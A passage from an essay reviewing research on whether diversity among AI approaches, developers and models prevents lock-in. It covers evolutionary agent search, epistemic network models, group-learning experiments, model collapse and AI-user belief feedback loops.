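The version without an archive is not a fair test of diversity because it also lacks selection. It continues from the newest agent that can edit code, even if that agent is worse than the one before. The version that always modifies the best agent is a better comparison. It achieved about two-thirds of the full program's improvement on both sets of tasks, and sometimes modifying weaker agents accounts for the remaining third.

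Weaker agents helped produce the best SWE-bench agent. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a program that modified only the best agent would probably have abandoned that line. Maintaining diversity also cost more, at about $22,000 for a full run on SWE-bench compared with about $10,000 for the version without an archive, although both ran for the same number of rounds.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents also rewrite their instructions for modifying themselves, and ran each version five times. In one test, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The median score was 0.71 with the archive and zero without it. The starting agent scored zero only because it answered in the wrong format, and at least three of the five runs without an archive apparently never fixed this, so the zero is less dramatic than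 it looks.

In a second test, agents designed rewards for training a four-legged robot. The medians were 0.37 with the archive and 0.12 without it. As in the 2025 experiment, the version without an archive kept every new agent, good or bad. The archive alone was not enough. When the researchers kept it but stopped agents from improving how they made modifications, the medians in the two tests were zero and 0.21.

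### Mixed results with islands

Several papers from 2026 find that islands help. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for useful ways to transform data before making predictions. Merging the islands into one population hurt performance more than any other change to the islands or to how they exchanged solutions, because the search settled too early on a few kinds of transformation. Exchanging solutions at fixed intervals was also worse than waiting until an island stopped improving, and choosing the source island at random was worse still. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) likewise calls interaction among islands essential for breakthroughs in its search for programs that predict a vehicle's air resistance.

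Adding islands does not always improve a search. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), a circle-packing search scored 2.619 with two islands and 2.589 with five. A signal-processing search scored 0.551 with two and 0.609 with five, but the results with five varied so much that the gain may be partly luck. On both problems, the system did worst without the step in which a language model suggests new tactics after progress stalls. So a capable model can supply new approaches to an existing population if prompted to do so.

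Diversity can also be wasteful or make little difference. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that near-duplicate starting programs use up an expensive computing budget, since a language model has to write each new candidate and a computer has to test it. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compared several families of search system, some with six islands. In its controlled comparison, every version's best result on the same benchmark fell between 0.857 and 0.877. No design's best result was clearly higher on that problem, though comparing only the best results could hide differences in how often or how quickly each version reached them.

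### From islands to companies

In *RankEvolve* (2026), a search for better document-retrieval programs, every new program stays on its parent's island, so the islands hold separate lineages, apart from occasional migration between them. Companies don't correspond to lineages as closely. In each of these experiments, a single research team also controlled all the islands. The results therefore support having several approaches, but not necessarily several owners. Separate owners matter if a single owner would drop an approach as soon as it fell behind.

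For an AI company, the equivalent of fitness is revenue, investment or benchmark scores, which can mislead it much as distance to the goal misled the robots. A company can't ignore all these measures, as novelty search would, because it needs revenue or investment to pay its staff. It may help if the field has several measures of success. In the AlphaEvolve experiments, pursuing several measures often improved results on the main one, perhaps because programs that excelled in different ways gave the language model more varied examples. Hospitals and programmers also want different things from AI, which could sustain different approaches. But if one general-purpose model serves both best, both will probably buy it.

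Companies exchange solutions by publishing research, hiring one another's staff and training models on rivals' outputs (distillation). A shared idea can help companies without making them alike. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run evolved with one of Anthropic's models, yet its design raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23 to 33 per cent. Distillation copies a model's behaviour more broadly, so it is closer to FunSearch replacing a failed island with a copy of a successful one.

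How much to copy is a problem for search programs too. *TIDE* (2026), which evolves problem-solving rules, measures how similar the code is on different islands. It warns that copying code directly between very different islands can disrupt their development. When a program stagnates, TIDE uses a language model to combine it with the best program overall, which preserves some of the local approach. The timing of exchange also differs in industry. In the feature-engineering search, an island imported ideas only after its own search stopped producing improvements, whereas a company has reason to copy a rival as soon as the rival pulls ahead.

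An archive keeps less successful approaches available at almost no cost. The nearest counterparts in industry are published papers, models that anyone can download, university research and rich companies willing to tolerate years of losses. But to revive an approach from an old paper, somebody has to pay for the people and computing power to bring it up to date. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each round cost about $275 on average, so giving a weak agent another chance was cheap. Giving a neglected approach to AI a similar chance could require training an entire new model.

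### What companies can do to one another

As in the proofs, the researchers enforced the rules that protected diversity, even when agents could rewrite themselves. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, Zhang and colleagues did not let agents change the archive or the method of choosing parents. The results therefore cannot show whether a population would preserve such rules if its members could remove them. An industry has no designer, so it is closer to the versions with the protection removed, although competition law, research grants and customers with different needs provide some protection.

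Unlike robots in a maze, companies can also change the landscape they search. A leading company can buy a promising rival, hire its best researchers or lobby for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In novelty search, a robot scores lower for finishing where many others have, so the population spreads out. Popularity often has the opposite effect in an industry, because a widely used model attracts investment and programmers who build on it. A better approach may then get harder to adopt the longer the field waits.

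People may also disagree about which approach is better. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, FunSearch works best when a computer can check solutions efficiently and measure how good each one is. No such check exists for moral views. The test in which agents predicted a conference's decisions had a similar problem, since no objective standard determined which papers deserved acceptance. The researchers scored agents on whether they matched the actual decisions, so the agents could only learn to reproduce the reviewers' judgement, including its mistakes. A search for better values could likewise reproduce the values of whoever designed the score.

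MAP-Elites avoids part of this problem because it returns the best solution of each kind without ranking the kinds against one another. People still have to decide what counts as a kind and how to compare solutions within it. Where they cannot agree, diversity may still be valuable because it keeps the question open, but the experiments did not measure that benefit.

### When one failure harms everyone

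Search programs can tolerate many failures because a failed candidate harms nobody. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, nearly half the new agents lost the ability to edit code, and the program discarded them. If a powerful AI system caused a permanent catastrophe, discarding the system would not undo the harm.

A simple calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose that each of n developers independently has a 50 per cent chance of finding a better path and a chance p of ruining everything. The field succeeds if at least one developer finds the path and none causes ruin, so

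chance of success = (1 − 0.5ⁿ) × (1 − p)ⁿ

| Developers | p = 0 | p = 2% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 45% |
| 2 | 75% | 72% | 61% |
| 3 | 88% | 82% | 64% |
| 4 | 94% | 86% | 62% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% | 57% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82% | 35% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 67% | 12% |

If failures are harmless, as they are in a search program, every extra developer helps. The best number is five if p is 2 per cent and three if p is 10 per cent. Comparing k developers with k − 1 shows that the last one improves the odds only if

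p < 1/(2ᵏ − 1)

This limit on tolerable danger is 33 per cent for the second developer, 14 per cent for the third, 3.2 per cent for the fifth and 1.6 per cent for the sixth. It falls by roughly half with each addition, because each new developer is less likely than the last to find something the others have missed.

The best number of developers is smaller if racing makes them more careless. If p, each developer's chance of causing ruin, is 2 per cent multiplied by the number of developers, so that five developers each have a 10 per cent chance, the best number drops from five to three. If p is 10 per cent multiplied by the number of developers, the best number drops from three to two.

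The formula also gives no value to staying on the present path. If the present path is half as good as the better one, and p doesn't depend on the number of developers, the best number is four at a 2 per cent risk and two at a 10 per cent risk. People who are fairly content with where AI is heading should therefore want fewer developers than people who think the whole field is on the wrong path.

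The developers' independence matters a great deal. If five developers all follow the same approach, they either all find the better path or all miss it, but each can still have its own accident. With p, each developer's chance of an accident, at 2 per cent, their chance of success is 0.5 × 0.98⁵, or 45 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for a lone developer.

A lone developer could also explore several approaches. If it tried three independent ones in harmless small-scale tests, and exposed the world to a 2 per cent risk only once, its chance of success would be 0.875 × 0.98, or 86 per cent, nearly as high as for five separate developers. But the small tests would have to reveal which approach was best, and the developer would need a reason to keep testing alternatives after its first approach became profitable.

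## Models and experiments on groups of people

Unlike search programs, which exchange solutions as programmed, people choose whom to copy. Researchers have studied how a group's success depends on who can see whose work. Some found that groups do better when members hear less from one another, and others found that groups do better when members hear more. The first finding would be a reason for AI developers to keep their work apart.

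### Why less contact might help

Lazer and Friedman's 2007 model simulates 100 people working on the same problem. Each person holds a string of yes-or-no choices, and their score depends on how the choices fit together. In each round, people copy a neighbour who has a better solution; otherwise, they try changing one choice at random. When everyone could see everyone else's solution, the group improved quickly and then got stuck, because everyone had copied the same fairly good solution. When solutions spread slowly, the group took longer but ended up with better ones.

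Zollman's model, which dates from 2007 and which Zollman refined in 2010, is about evidence. Suppose ten doctors each treat 1,000 patients a round. An old drug cures exactly half of them. A new one cures 50.1 per cent, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9. Each prescribes whichever drug seems better and learns from the results of the colleagues they can see. If a batch of n patients on the new drug produces k cures, a doctor who sees it multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by

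(0.501/0.499)^(2k − n)

With 480 cures, that factor is about 0.85. A doctor who was 52 per cent confident in the new drug drops to 48 per cent and returns to the old one. Roughly one batch in ten produces 480 cures or fewer, even though the new drug is better.

In a fully connected group, every doctor sees the same unlucky run of results, and they may all give up on the new drug. Nobody then collects more evidence about it, so the mistake is permanent. If the doctors form a ring and each sees only two colleagues' results, fewer of them see the unlucky results, and the rest keep testing. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups learned more slowly but were more likely to settle on the better drug.

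Stubborn doctors can protect a group in the same way, because it takes more evidence to change their minds. But the disagreement has to end eventually. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes Zollman's finding that combining limited contact with extreme starting beliefs made diversity last too long, and the group did worse than with either alone.

### How narrow the effect is

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports at least 10,000 runs of Zollman's model for each of many settings, in which the advantage of sparse groups usually disappeared. Zollman had thought it would hold whatever the difference between the two options. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new drug cured 51 per cent of patients, and zero from 52.5 per cent upwards. The advantage disappears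 because misleading batches become rare as the drug's cure rate rises. A drug that cures 50.1 per cent will cure fewer than half the patients in about 46 per cent of batches, but one that cures 52.5 per cent will do so in about 5 per cent.

Larger groups also need less protection, since they collect more evidence. With 100 doctors and a cure rate of 50.1 per cent, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.12 per cent of the time and the ring 100 per cent. The fully connected group took 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977. If nobody could reverse the choice, avoiding a 0.88 per cent chance of error might justify waiting about a hundred times as long, but developers in a race are unlikely to wait.

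A few AI developers comparing two training methods that differ slightly in safety might fall within the narrow range where less contact helps. Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues think it would be better for researchers to keep testing the option that looks worse, or to demand more evidence before they settle, than to withhold data. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* also cites a model by Holman and Bruner in which some participants only try to win others over to their own view. Well-connected groups did better in that model. It may be the more relevant one, because AI companies have an interest in promoting their own methods.

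Difficulty also matters in Lazer and Friedman's model. In *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014) varied the difficulty by changing how strongly the 20 choices in each string depended on one another. They compared a fully connected group with one arranged in a line, and counted how often anyone found the best solution. The line did better on problems of medium difficulty. The arrangement made almost no difference on easy problems, which both groups solved, or on very hard ones, where a neighbour's good solution gave little clue to where the best one was.

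### What happened with real people

Mason and Watts's *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012) reports 256 online experiments that tested the idea. Groups of 16 people searched a map for the best place to drill for oil. In each of 15 rounds, everyone picked a spot and saw what they and three neighbours had earned. The researchers arranged the links between neighbours in eight ways, with the average path from one person to another ranging from 2.2 to 3.9 links. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on complicated maps, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's prediction.

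Mason and Watts attributed this to the way people copy. According to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), participants copied only partly and inexactly, which preserved enough variety for fast communication to help. The result is also weaker than it first appears, because although well-connected groups earned more on average, Herrmann and colleagues point out that these groups were not significantly more likely to find the best spot.

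A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 data scientists and statisticians to build models that predicted, for example, a company's weekly sales. Participants could include or leave out each of 14 variables, giving 16,384 possible models. They could add or remove one variable at a time or copy someone else's model. In each of eight trials, people in one group saw their group's four best models, while people in the other saw only the models of four fixed neighbours.

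After the first round, the average model in the well-connected groups was 69 per cent better. By the end, the sparse groups were ahead in all eight trials, and their best models were 20 per cent better on average. The sparse groups found the best possible model in four trials, and the well-connected groups never did. People in both kinds of group experimented equally often, but those in the sparse groups started from more varied models, so they tested a wider range.

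The software in this experiment sent participants back to their previous model whenever a new one scored worse. They couldn't accept a worse score on the way to a better one, so they could leave a local optimum only by copying someone who already had a better score. Players on the oil map, by contrast, could drill anywhere at any time. Brackbill and Centola say their design represents businesses under pressure to show continual improvement. An AI company that must beat its last model at every release is in a similar position.

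How people learn from their contacts also matters. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) reproduced both of the conflicting results in simulations by changing how members learned. Sparsely connected groups did better than well-connected ones when members copied the best solution they could see, but worse when members followed the most common one.

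In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulate people whose different skills let them see different ways to improve a solution. Each person can copy a neighbour's solution or ask what the neighbour would do in their place. When people only copied, they did better in a line than in a fully connected group, and on complex problems the best solution anyone found was worse than if they had all worked alone. When they only asked for advice, they did better in the fully connected group. By analogy, AI companies might gain from discussing each other's methods but lose from distilling each other's models.

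### Two paths that have to meet

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) reports the experiment closest to capability lock-in. In it, 144 students in 24 groups of six played a game about developing a remedy for a virus. Players combined three ingredients at a time, and the best combinations unlocked new ingredients. One path led through ingredients A1, A2 and A3, and the other through B1, B2 and B3. Going further required combining A3 with B3, so a group had to complete both paths.

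In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of 72 trials. The other groups consisted of three pairs. Each pair worked alone for 36 trials. After that, individual players occasionally visited another pair for three trials at a time.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Found B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Found both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

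All seven groups that found both paths combined them. The fully connected groups did better early on, but they reached their best remedy after only 35 trials on average. Once one player had made progress on one path, the others copied that player, and starting over on the other path would have lowered their scores for a while. Derex and Boyd call this a "lock-in effect", though any player could have started over at any time.

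Separating the pairs did not guarantee variety, since all three pairs took the same path in three of the twelve partly connected groups. That number would be expected if each pair had chosen by coin toss, because three coins land the same way a quarter of the time. Three AI companies that made one such choice independently would also have a one-in-four chance of leaving an alternative untried, and a higher chance if they shared investors and training data.

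The benefit also depended on the game's design, which made the two paths equally good and placed the best remedies where they met. It isn't known whether there are neglected approaches to AI that would be as valuable in combination with today's. Pairs also needed contact with other pairs, because without it they would have had to complete both paths themselves to combine the discoveries. As in the theorems about islands, the best arrangement lies between isolation and constant exchange. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, likewise find that intermediate levels of separation are best for accumulating innovations.

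### Diverse solvers and the best solvers

In the studies so far, everyone in a group had much the same abilities. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a group of people who think differently can beat a group of the best individual problem-solvers. In their simulation, possible solutions are arranged in a ring, each with a random score. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11, checks the solutions that many places ahead, and moves to one if its score is higher. Team members take turns, each continuing from where the last one got stuck.

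Variety helps because a team with more step lengths gets stuck at fewer places. A solver with three step lengths gets stuck wherever the current score is higher than the three others in view. If the scores are random, each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so the solver gets stuck at a quarter of all places. A team whose members have six different step lengths between them gets stuck at one place in seven, and a team with twelve at one in thirteen. The best individuals tend to have similar step lengths, so a team of them may have fewer different ones than a team picked at random.

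Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that for every solution except the best, at least one type of solver can improve on it. A large enough random team will include every type, so it can always reach the best solution. If the pool of candidates is large enough, the top performers will all be copies of the single best solver, so they get stuck wherever that solver does.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial, because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion, and that random selection explains the teams' success in the simulation better than diversity does. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity is the better explanation, and that the dispute shows a need to be clearer about what diversity means. The ring supports Singer's explanation, because four solvers with steps of 1–2–3, 4–5–6, 7–8–9 and 10–11–12 cover every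 length up to twelve without being drawn at random.

Singer's reply defends the interpretation of the simulation, but the theorem still depends on strong assumptions. If every AI developer has the same blind spot, none of them can improve on the field's position, and adding more developers who share it will not help. Hong and Page also assume that solvers agree about which of two solutions is better, so the theorem has little bearing on value lock-in, where people disagree about what is better.

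### From diverse agents to many companies

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, apply this research to AI. They criticize companies for building, testing and marketing single models, and argue that teams of diverse AI agents are more likely to make major discoveries. They claim such teams have three benefits.

The first is breadth. Agents with different methods explore more of the possible solutions, a claim that relies on Hong and Page. The second is sustained exploration, in which some agents keep working on an unpopular idea until there is enough evidence to judge it. For example, a 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and research on the idea nearly stopped, but a few dissenters continued and eventually proved it right. The third is that a team can be cautious and bold at once, because some members check the evidence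 carefully while others pursue ideas that are unlikely to succeed.

Singer and Garzino Demo overstate the case when they write that diverse communities "routinely outperform even the most capable individuals on complex problems". The second benefit rests partly on work by Zollman and by Lazer and Friedman, and later models and experiments show that it depends on how difficult the problem is and how members learn. The third benefit is easier to accept because it requires only a reliable way to tell good long shots from bad ones, not a particular pattern of communication.

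An argument for diverse agents doesn't by itself support having many companies, because one company could build agents that differ. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* describes three ways to do this. A company can make one model's answers more random, or tell copies of it to reason from different perspectives, such as an economist's and a political theorist's. Both methods need only one model. The third, varying the training data or the architecture (the basic design of the network), produces the deepest differences and takes several models, but a single company could train them all.

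Even the easiest method can make a large difference. In an experiment by He and colleagues, groups of 16 agents, all running the same language model, played Mason and Watts's game. Adding a one-sentence instruction to choose their first spot at random raised earnings by more than three times the difference between the eight networks. Shorter paths helped these agents only when the prompt included that instruction. As in FunSearch's repeated runs, a single model supplied useful variety. It might not do so on a task where the model's training left a gap, because all the copies would share that gap.

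Singer and Garzino Demo note that in a hierarchy, a cautious manager might suppress a wild idea before anyone could develop it, so they recommend separate groups with separate sources of funding. A single company could set up such groups internally, so the case for many companies also assumes that one owner would let the variety shrink and that several owners would not. The second assumption is doubtful, because the benchmarks that push one company towards a single top-scoring model push its rivals in the same direction.

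The paper is also about making discoveries rather than preventing lock-in. A superb team of diverse agents that all work for one company might help it pull further ahead of its rivals, however much the agents disagree with each other. Diversity inside the company would then make capability lock-in more likely.

### Boundaries between organisations

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, model how people use AI and find a protective role for boundaries between groups. Some people use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves. Others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result. In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in their group, whose skill is z. The learner's new skill is a random draw from

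Gumbel(z − α, β)

This is a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, and it peaks at z − α. So α measures how far learners typically fall short of z, and β measures how widely their results vary. Using AI lowers both, and substitutes lower them more than complements do. In one of the paper's comparisons, complements reduce α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while substitutes halve both.

Suppose a group has 100 members, with α = 3 and β = 1 before anyone uses AI. The average learner then ends up at z − α + 0.58β, and the best of the 100 at about z − α + 5.18β. The results below are relative to the previous generation's best.

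| Use of AI | Average member | New best member |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.4 | +2.2 |
| Complement | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| Substitute | −1.2 | +1.1 |

In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, people who use AI as a substitute do better on average, so others copy them. But each generation learns from the best member of the previous one, and without wide variation the best member improves slowly. A population that adopted AI as a substitute led at first, but one that adopted it as a complement overtook it after 18 generations.

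When people can copy anyone's habits, substitutes take over before that long-run advantage appears. Boundaries between groups can prevent this. If people mostly copy members of their own group, a group that uses complements has time to pull ahead, and outsiders then adopt its habit. The boundaries have to be strong. In one run, complements spread when people looked within their own group 85 per cent of the time, but in a wider set of runs with different settings, they spread reliably only above about 90 per cent.

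Zhong and colleagues conclude that policy should preserve boundaries between organisations and promote a diversity of AI models. Their simulations support only the first recommendation, because they assume a single general AI system. The groups in the simulations are users of that system, such as firms, professions or countries. The protection comes from separation between these groups, so it could exist with one AI developer and be absent with twenty if their customers all copied one another's habits. The result also depends on the assumption that AI narrows the range of what people produce. The researchers acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical validation, and that people who combine several AI systems might behave differently.

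## Experiments on language models that learn from each other and their users

Language models learn from text, and more and more of that text comes from other language models or from people who use them. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) cites an estimate that AI had generated up to 40 per cent of the content on popular sites such as Quora. Companies' models therefore learn from one another even when no company intends it. If this makes the models alike, the field could lose its diversity even if no companies merge.

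### Model collapse and knowledge collapse

When each model in a series learns from text written by the one before it, the models gradually get worse, which researchers call model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the models lose rare patterns first, while average performance still looks stable. Later their output becomes narrower and less accurate, and in extreme cases it turns into nonsense.

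A rare fact can disappear by chance when each model learns from texts written by the previous one. If a model mentions the fact in one text in 1,000 on average and writes 1,000 texts for its successor, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions it. A successor that learns only from those texts cannot recover the fact, and neither can any later model in the chain. Hodel and West fear that this could lead to knowledge collapse, in which a society that relies on such models ends up with a narrow and possibly false set of ideas. If people also lost their other sources, this collapse would be a form of belief lock-in.

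Researchers disagree about how likely this is. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even a small fraction of generated text can trigger collapse. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work arguing that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training. Vu and colleagues review several studies which found that errors stay bounded if developers add generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it. They conclude from published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models that developers do reuse old data and add new material from the web. That should protect knowledge that people wrote down before chatbots existed, but it does less to protect newer ideas.

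An experimental flaw also sped up some laboratory collapses. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traces the rapid loss of varied wording in one common set-up to a reused random seed, the number that fixes which word a model picks when several are likely. Reusing the seed makes the model repeat the same phrases, which training then reinforces. Without the reused seed, five of the models drifted slowly, while three became incoherent even though their wording stayed varied.

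### One model or sixteen

Hodel and West tested whether several models resist collapse better than one. They divided about 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote continuations of the passages in it. The researchers pooled and shuffled all the continuations, then divided them equally again for the next round. After the first round, the models trained on no human text.

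Every group had the same total amount of text and computing power, so each model in the group of sixteen got a sixteenth of the text that a lone model got. Hodel and West ran ten rounds with OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and again with GPT-2, which is about the same size.

They scored the models by perplexity on Wikipedia text that none of them had trained on. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

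perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

A single model had the lowest average perplexity over the first three rounds with OPT and the first two with GPT-2, but it then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models did best in both families. The group of sixteen started badly because each model had so little text to learn from, but it improved as the rounds went on. Its poor start still worsened its final score, which averages all ten rounds. When Hodel and West extended the OPT run to twenty rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

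The best number of models was higher when each model was larger. With models of about 350 million parameters, sixteen did best over ten rounds. That was the most Hodel and West tried, so the true optimum may be higher. A single larger model began with better predictions than a single small one but collapsed more severely. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real Wikipedia text in each round helped the single model most, but it hardly changed which number of models was best.

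### Why more models helped

Hodel and West explain the result by comparing the training text with the model that learns from it:

gap = distance from text to truth − distance from model to truth

"Truth" here means the full range of genuine text. If a model is 5 units from it and the training text is 3 units from it, the gap is −2 and training helps. If the text is 8 units away, the gap is +3 and training does harm. A model's own output is no closer to the truth than the model is, so the model has little to learn from it. But a model trained on history articles can still learn from the output of one trained on chemistry articles.

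Splitting the data also helps because each of sixteen models takes in only a sixteenth of the text once it has become harmful. If this explained the whole result, the experiment would show little about diversity. But single models deteriorated about equally when they trained on different amounts of their own text. Adding a second, similar model did not prevent collapse either, while pairing an OPT model with a GPT-2 model worked better than pairing two models from the same family. These checks involved only one or two models at a time, but they suggest that the differences between models mattered.

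Vu and colleagues found that the developers of early large models often drew on the same sources, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Companies do not divide the web among themselves as Hodel and West divided Wikipedia. Adding another company that trains on the same archive is more like adding a similar model than splitting the data. Like the tests of search programs, Hodel and West's experiment supports having varied models more than having varied owners.

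The models were also tiny by current standards, and perplexity measures only how well they predict old text. If the original articles had contained a prejudice, a group of models that preserved it would have scored better than a group that corrected it. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether models lose knowledge, and much less about whether they can escape a false belief present from the start.

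### When one supplier writes most of the text

Hodel and West gave every model an equal share of the pool. In practice, a few companies may produce most of the text that everyone learns from. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, tested unequal shares with eight models from six organisations, each with one to three billion parameters. In each of five generations, the models wrote a pool of 2,100 texts, and every model then trained on the whole pool, starting again from its original weights. Phi-2 wrote 12.5, 28, 50 or 90 per cent of the pool, and the other seven models wrote equal parts of the rest.

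All eight models drifted in the same direction, whatever Phi-2's share. With equal shares, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand over the five generations, and the text became harder to predict. The models did not start repeating themselves. Phi-2 did not pull the other models towards its own style. Liu and Han had chosen it because its writing differed most from that of the other models, which would have made a pull easy to see.

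When Phi-2 wrote 90 per cent of the pool, the group had drifted about as far after five generations as the group with equal shares had after two and a half. By the formula for the effective number, this pool had about 1.7 equal suppliers instead of eight. The group with fewer effective suppliers therefore declined more slowly, the opposite of what one might expect from Hodel and West. The effect also depended on which model was the supplier. When SmolLM2 wrote half the pool, the drift slowed less than it did with Phi-2, and with Qwen3-1.7B it did not slow at all.

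The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which is the better guide. Hodel and West's models kept their training from one round to the next and each received a different part of the pool, whereas Liu and Han's started afresh each round and were all trained on the same texts. But the newer result suggests that the number of suppliers is a poor measure of protection. Eight equal suppliers did not correct one another's drift, because they all tended to drift the same way. Human text slowed the drift more effectively. When it replaced half of a pool in which Phi-2 had written 50 per cent, the group's drift lagged by a further 1.7 generations, although its direction did not change.

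Whether the eight models grew more alike depends on the measure used. Liu and Han used two programs that turn texts into points, placing similar texts close together. Over five generations, the average distance between the models fell by about four-fifths according to one program but hardly changed according to the other.

### How exchange reduces differences

Vu and colleagues found that learning from other models' output can teach a model concepts missing from its own data, but can also make the models perform more alike on tasks they share. A field of AI developers faces the same trade-off as a search program that allows migration between islands, because exchange spreads other traits along with useful discoveries.

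Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, calculate how much difference survives. In their model, each developer has some real data of its own and also trains on text from a network of models. If exchange is symmetrical and every model reproduces its training data accurately, then in the long run

difference between models ≤ difference between their real data / (1 + λμ)²

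Here λ is the weight of generated data relative to real data, so λ = 1 means that half the training data is generated. The number μ measures how well connected the network is and is 0 if the network splits into parts that exchange nothing. The formula measures difference as variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

With four developers, μ = 1 if they all learn equally from all four models, and μ = 0.2 if they form two pairs and take only a tenth of their generated data from the other pair. The table shows the largest difference that can remain, as a share of the difference between the developers' real data.

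| Exchange | Half the data generated | Three-quarters generated |
|---|---|---|
| All four learn equally from all | 25% | 6% |
| Two pairs with little contact | 69% | 39% |

Both rows have four developers, but the loosely connected ones can keep far more of their differences. The models also never become identical as long as each developer has real data that the others lack. Wei and colleagues tested the prediction on four small image generators that had learned from different sets of pictures. Denser exchange and more generated data generally made the images more alike. They did not test language models. When each generator trained only on its own output, some of the variety came from the generators breaking down, so difference is not always a good sign.

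### Users who hear their own opinions back

Users may take a chatbot's agreement as independent support for their opinion, even if the chatbot learned that opinion from them. Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when this would entrench a false belief.

In the model, N participants try to estimate an unknown number, such as the true effect of a policy. One participant is the AI, and the other N − 1 are its users. In each round, all of them receive a new measurement with some random error. They combine their own measurements with the beliefs that others report, giving more weight to confident reports and to sources they trust. Their confidence changes by the rule

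new confidence = confidence from own measurements + W × others' confidence

W is the trust matrix, a table with a row and a column for every participant. The entry in row i and column j is the trust i places in j's reported belief. An entry of 0 means i ignores j, 1 means i trusts j as much as itself, and 0.15 means i discounts j's confidence by 85 per cent. The AI places trust λ₁ in each user, each user places trust λ₂ in the AI, and users don't talk to one another.

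The trouble is double counting. Suppose the users happen to start with measurements that are slightly too high. The AI collects these and reports a high estimate. The users take that as fresh evidence and become more confident, and the AI then learns from their greater confidence. If every user's confidence rises by one unit, the AI's rises by (N − 1)λ₁. When the AI reports back, each user's confidence rises by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The loop therefore feeds itself if

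(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while evidence accumulates at a steady rate. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the group stays certain of whatever value the early errors produced. Below the threshold, the evidence outweighs the borrowed confidence and everyone converges on the truth. The group approached the truth in all 15 numerical runs with the product at 0.9 and settled on a false value in all 15 runs at 1.1.

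With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. This low threshold depends on the AI treating every user as a separate source. If the AI averaged its 100 users, giving each a weight of 0.01, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people discount large crowds, and that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gains independently of its users can pull a group away from lock-in.

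The participants also never notice that their own opinions are coming back to them. Their private measurements still average out to the truth, so anyone who relied only on those would discover the error. The paper states its theorem about these private averages, but the proof concerns the beliefs people form after listening to others. Real users may be less naive, or they may not keep a separate record of what they thought before asking a chatbot.

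### Several providers

Qiu and colleagues calculate the threshold only for a single AI, but their general theorem covers any trust matrix. Under the theorem, lock-in occurs if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which borrowed confidence eventually multiplies in each round, is greater than 1. The figures in this part come from applying the theorem to several providers and are not in their paper.

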